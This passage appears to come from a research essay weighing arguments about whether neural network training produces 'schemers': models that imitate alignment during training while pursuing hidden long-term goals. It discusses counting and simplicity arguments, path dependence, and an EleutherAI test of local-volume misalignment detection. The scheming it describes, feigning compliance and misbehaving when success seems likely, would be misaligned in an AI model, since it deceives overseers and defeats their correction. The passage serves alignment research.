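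Hubinger's comparison also assumes that scheming needs almost no extra machinery. Suppose the intended objective takes 1,000 bits to specify and the schemer's goal takes 50. If everything else is equal, the schemer has 2^950 times the weight under a prior that halves with each extra bit. But if the schemer needs another 1,000 bits to recognize when it is in training and decide when to stop behaving as intended, the intended model has 2^50 times the weight.

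A schemer must also know what its developers want in order to imitate an aligned model. An aligned model with the same knowledge could refer to it instead of storing a second copy of what the developers want, as Luther refers to the Bible. Hubinger thinks this reference is hard to get right, but doesn't estimate how many bits it would take.

Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior dramatically at a subtle sign that it could succeed. They also argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. The second argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many tokens. Both arguments give some reason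 to expect schemers to occupy less parameter-space volume, but neither shows how much less.

Elliott and colleagues' theory of reinforcement learning suggests a more worrying possibility, that any finite amount of training may favor simpler but less aligned policies. However, the corner-seeking policy in their experiment also earned less reward, whereas schemers are a concern because they might earn as much reward as intended models.

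The nearest thing to a measurement of the volume of schemers is a 2025 experiment by EleutherAI, a research group. It tested whether the local volume around a model could reveal misalignment, on the theory that small changes to the weights might alter a strategizing model's behavior more than an ordinary model's. According to PulseAugur's *EleutherAI finds local volume measurement ineffective for detecting model misalignment*, the method performed worse than one that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its weights. Even if it had worked, it would only have compared regions around individual models, without measuring the total volume of all schemers.

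### Why schemers differ from networks that overfit

After September 2025, commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay debated what training data can rule out. One cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The agent then learned the intended goal even though countless stranger goals also fit the new episodes, so simply counting goals would have predicted the wrong result.

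Another commenter replied that this kind of correction doesn't work on schemers. An episode with the coin on the left penalizes an agent that always goes right, but a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, because doing what training rewards serves almost any long-term goal.

Each new training example eliminates many of the networks that only memorize, because they get it wrong, but it eliminates few capable schemers. The proof that random search can generalize doesn't rule out schemers either, because it bounds errors only on new inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. A schemer could satisfy that bound and still misbehave in the rare situations where it expects to succeed. So good results on ordinary test data are strong evidence against overfitting but weak evidence against scheming.

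The reply assumes that the model already understands its training and can plan far ahead. The commenter conceded that counting provides negligible evidence if something else prevents models from scheming. Random weights would almost never produce this understanding and ability to plan, but developers may train both into a model for ordinary tasks. A fair comparison of volumes would therefore include only models that have both, whatever their goals.

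### When the order of learning matters

All these comparisons concern the end of training. They matter less if the result depends on what a network learns first, which Hubinger calls high path dependence. With low path dependence, similar training runs all reach essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger cites evidence for low path dependence from the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between training and random sampling, and from grokking (delayed generalization) on arithmetic. Hubinger also cites evidence for high path dependence, including copies of BERT that generalized very differently after the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail under identical settings. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

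A posterior sampler also gives different results from run to run whenever several solutions have substantial volume, so different results from identical settings don't by themselves show that the path matters. Better evidence would be early events that predict the final result, or solutions that appear much more or less often than their volumes imply. The image networks that first memorized random labels are clearer evidence that the path matters, since plain SGD never repaired most of the damage.

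High path dependence would weaken the counting argument without removing the concern about scheming. Hubinger describes a path that could lead there:

1. Early in training, the model picks up rough goals, such as going right.
2. It then learns how its training works, and now knows more about what the developers want than its own goals reflect.
3. Gradient descent could correct those goals or make the model refer to the developers' objective, but Hubinger expects either to take many small corrections. Extending the rough goals into the long term might take only a small change. The model would then have a reason to do exactly what training rewards, so its performance would improve immediately.
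4. From then on, the content of the goals no longer affects the loss, so gradient descent has no reason to change them.

Carlsmith objected that Belrose and Pope had left out arguments of this kind. In one, the model develops long-term goals before it understands its training, and those goals become fixed once it does. In another, the model's goal is still imperfect when it comes to understand its training, and gradient descent moves it to the nearest goal that earns the maximum reward. The number of schemer-like goals still matters in the second argument, because one is more likely to be nearby if they are common. But Carlsmith doesn't regard either argument as a restatement of the counting argument.

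The crucial third step in Hubinger's path is speculative. A model that cares slightly more about the future might perform no better in training until it also reasons that complying with training will serve its goals. Gradient descent would then have no small improvement to follow toward scheming.

A path argument depends on the volume of starting weights from which training leads to scheming. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this kind of volume for a given final behavior by measuring how much of the neighborhood around an initialization leads to that behavior. They might use the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the final weights change when the initial weights do. They have not yet tried this method, and researchers would need a training run that produced a schemer before they could apply it to scheming.
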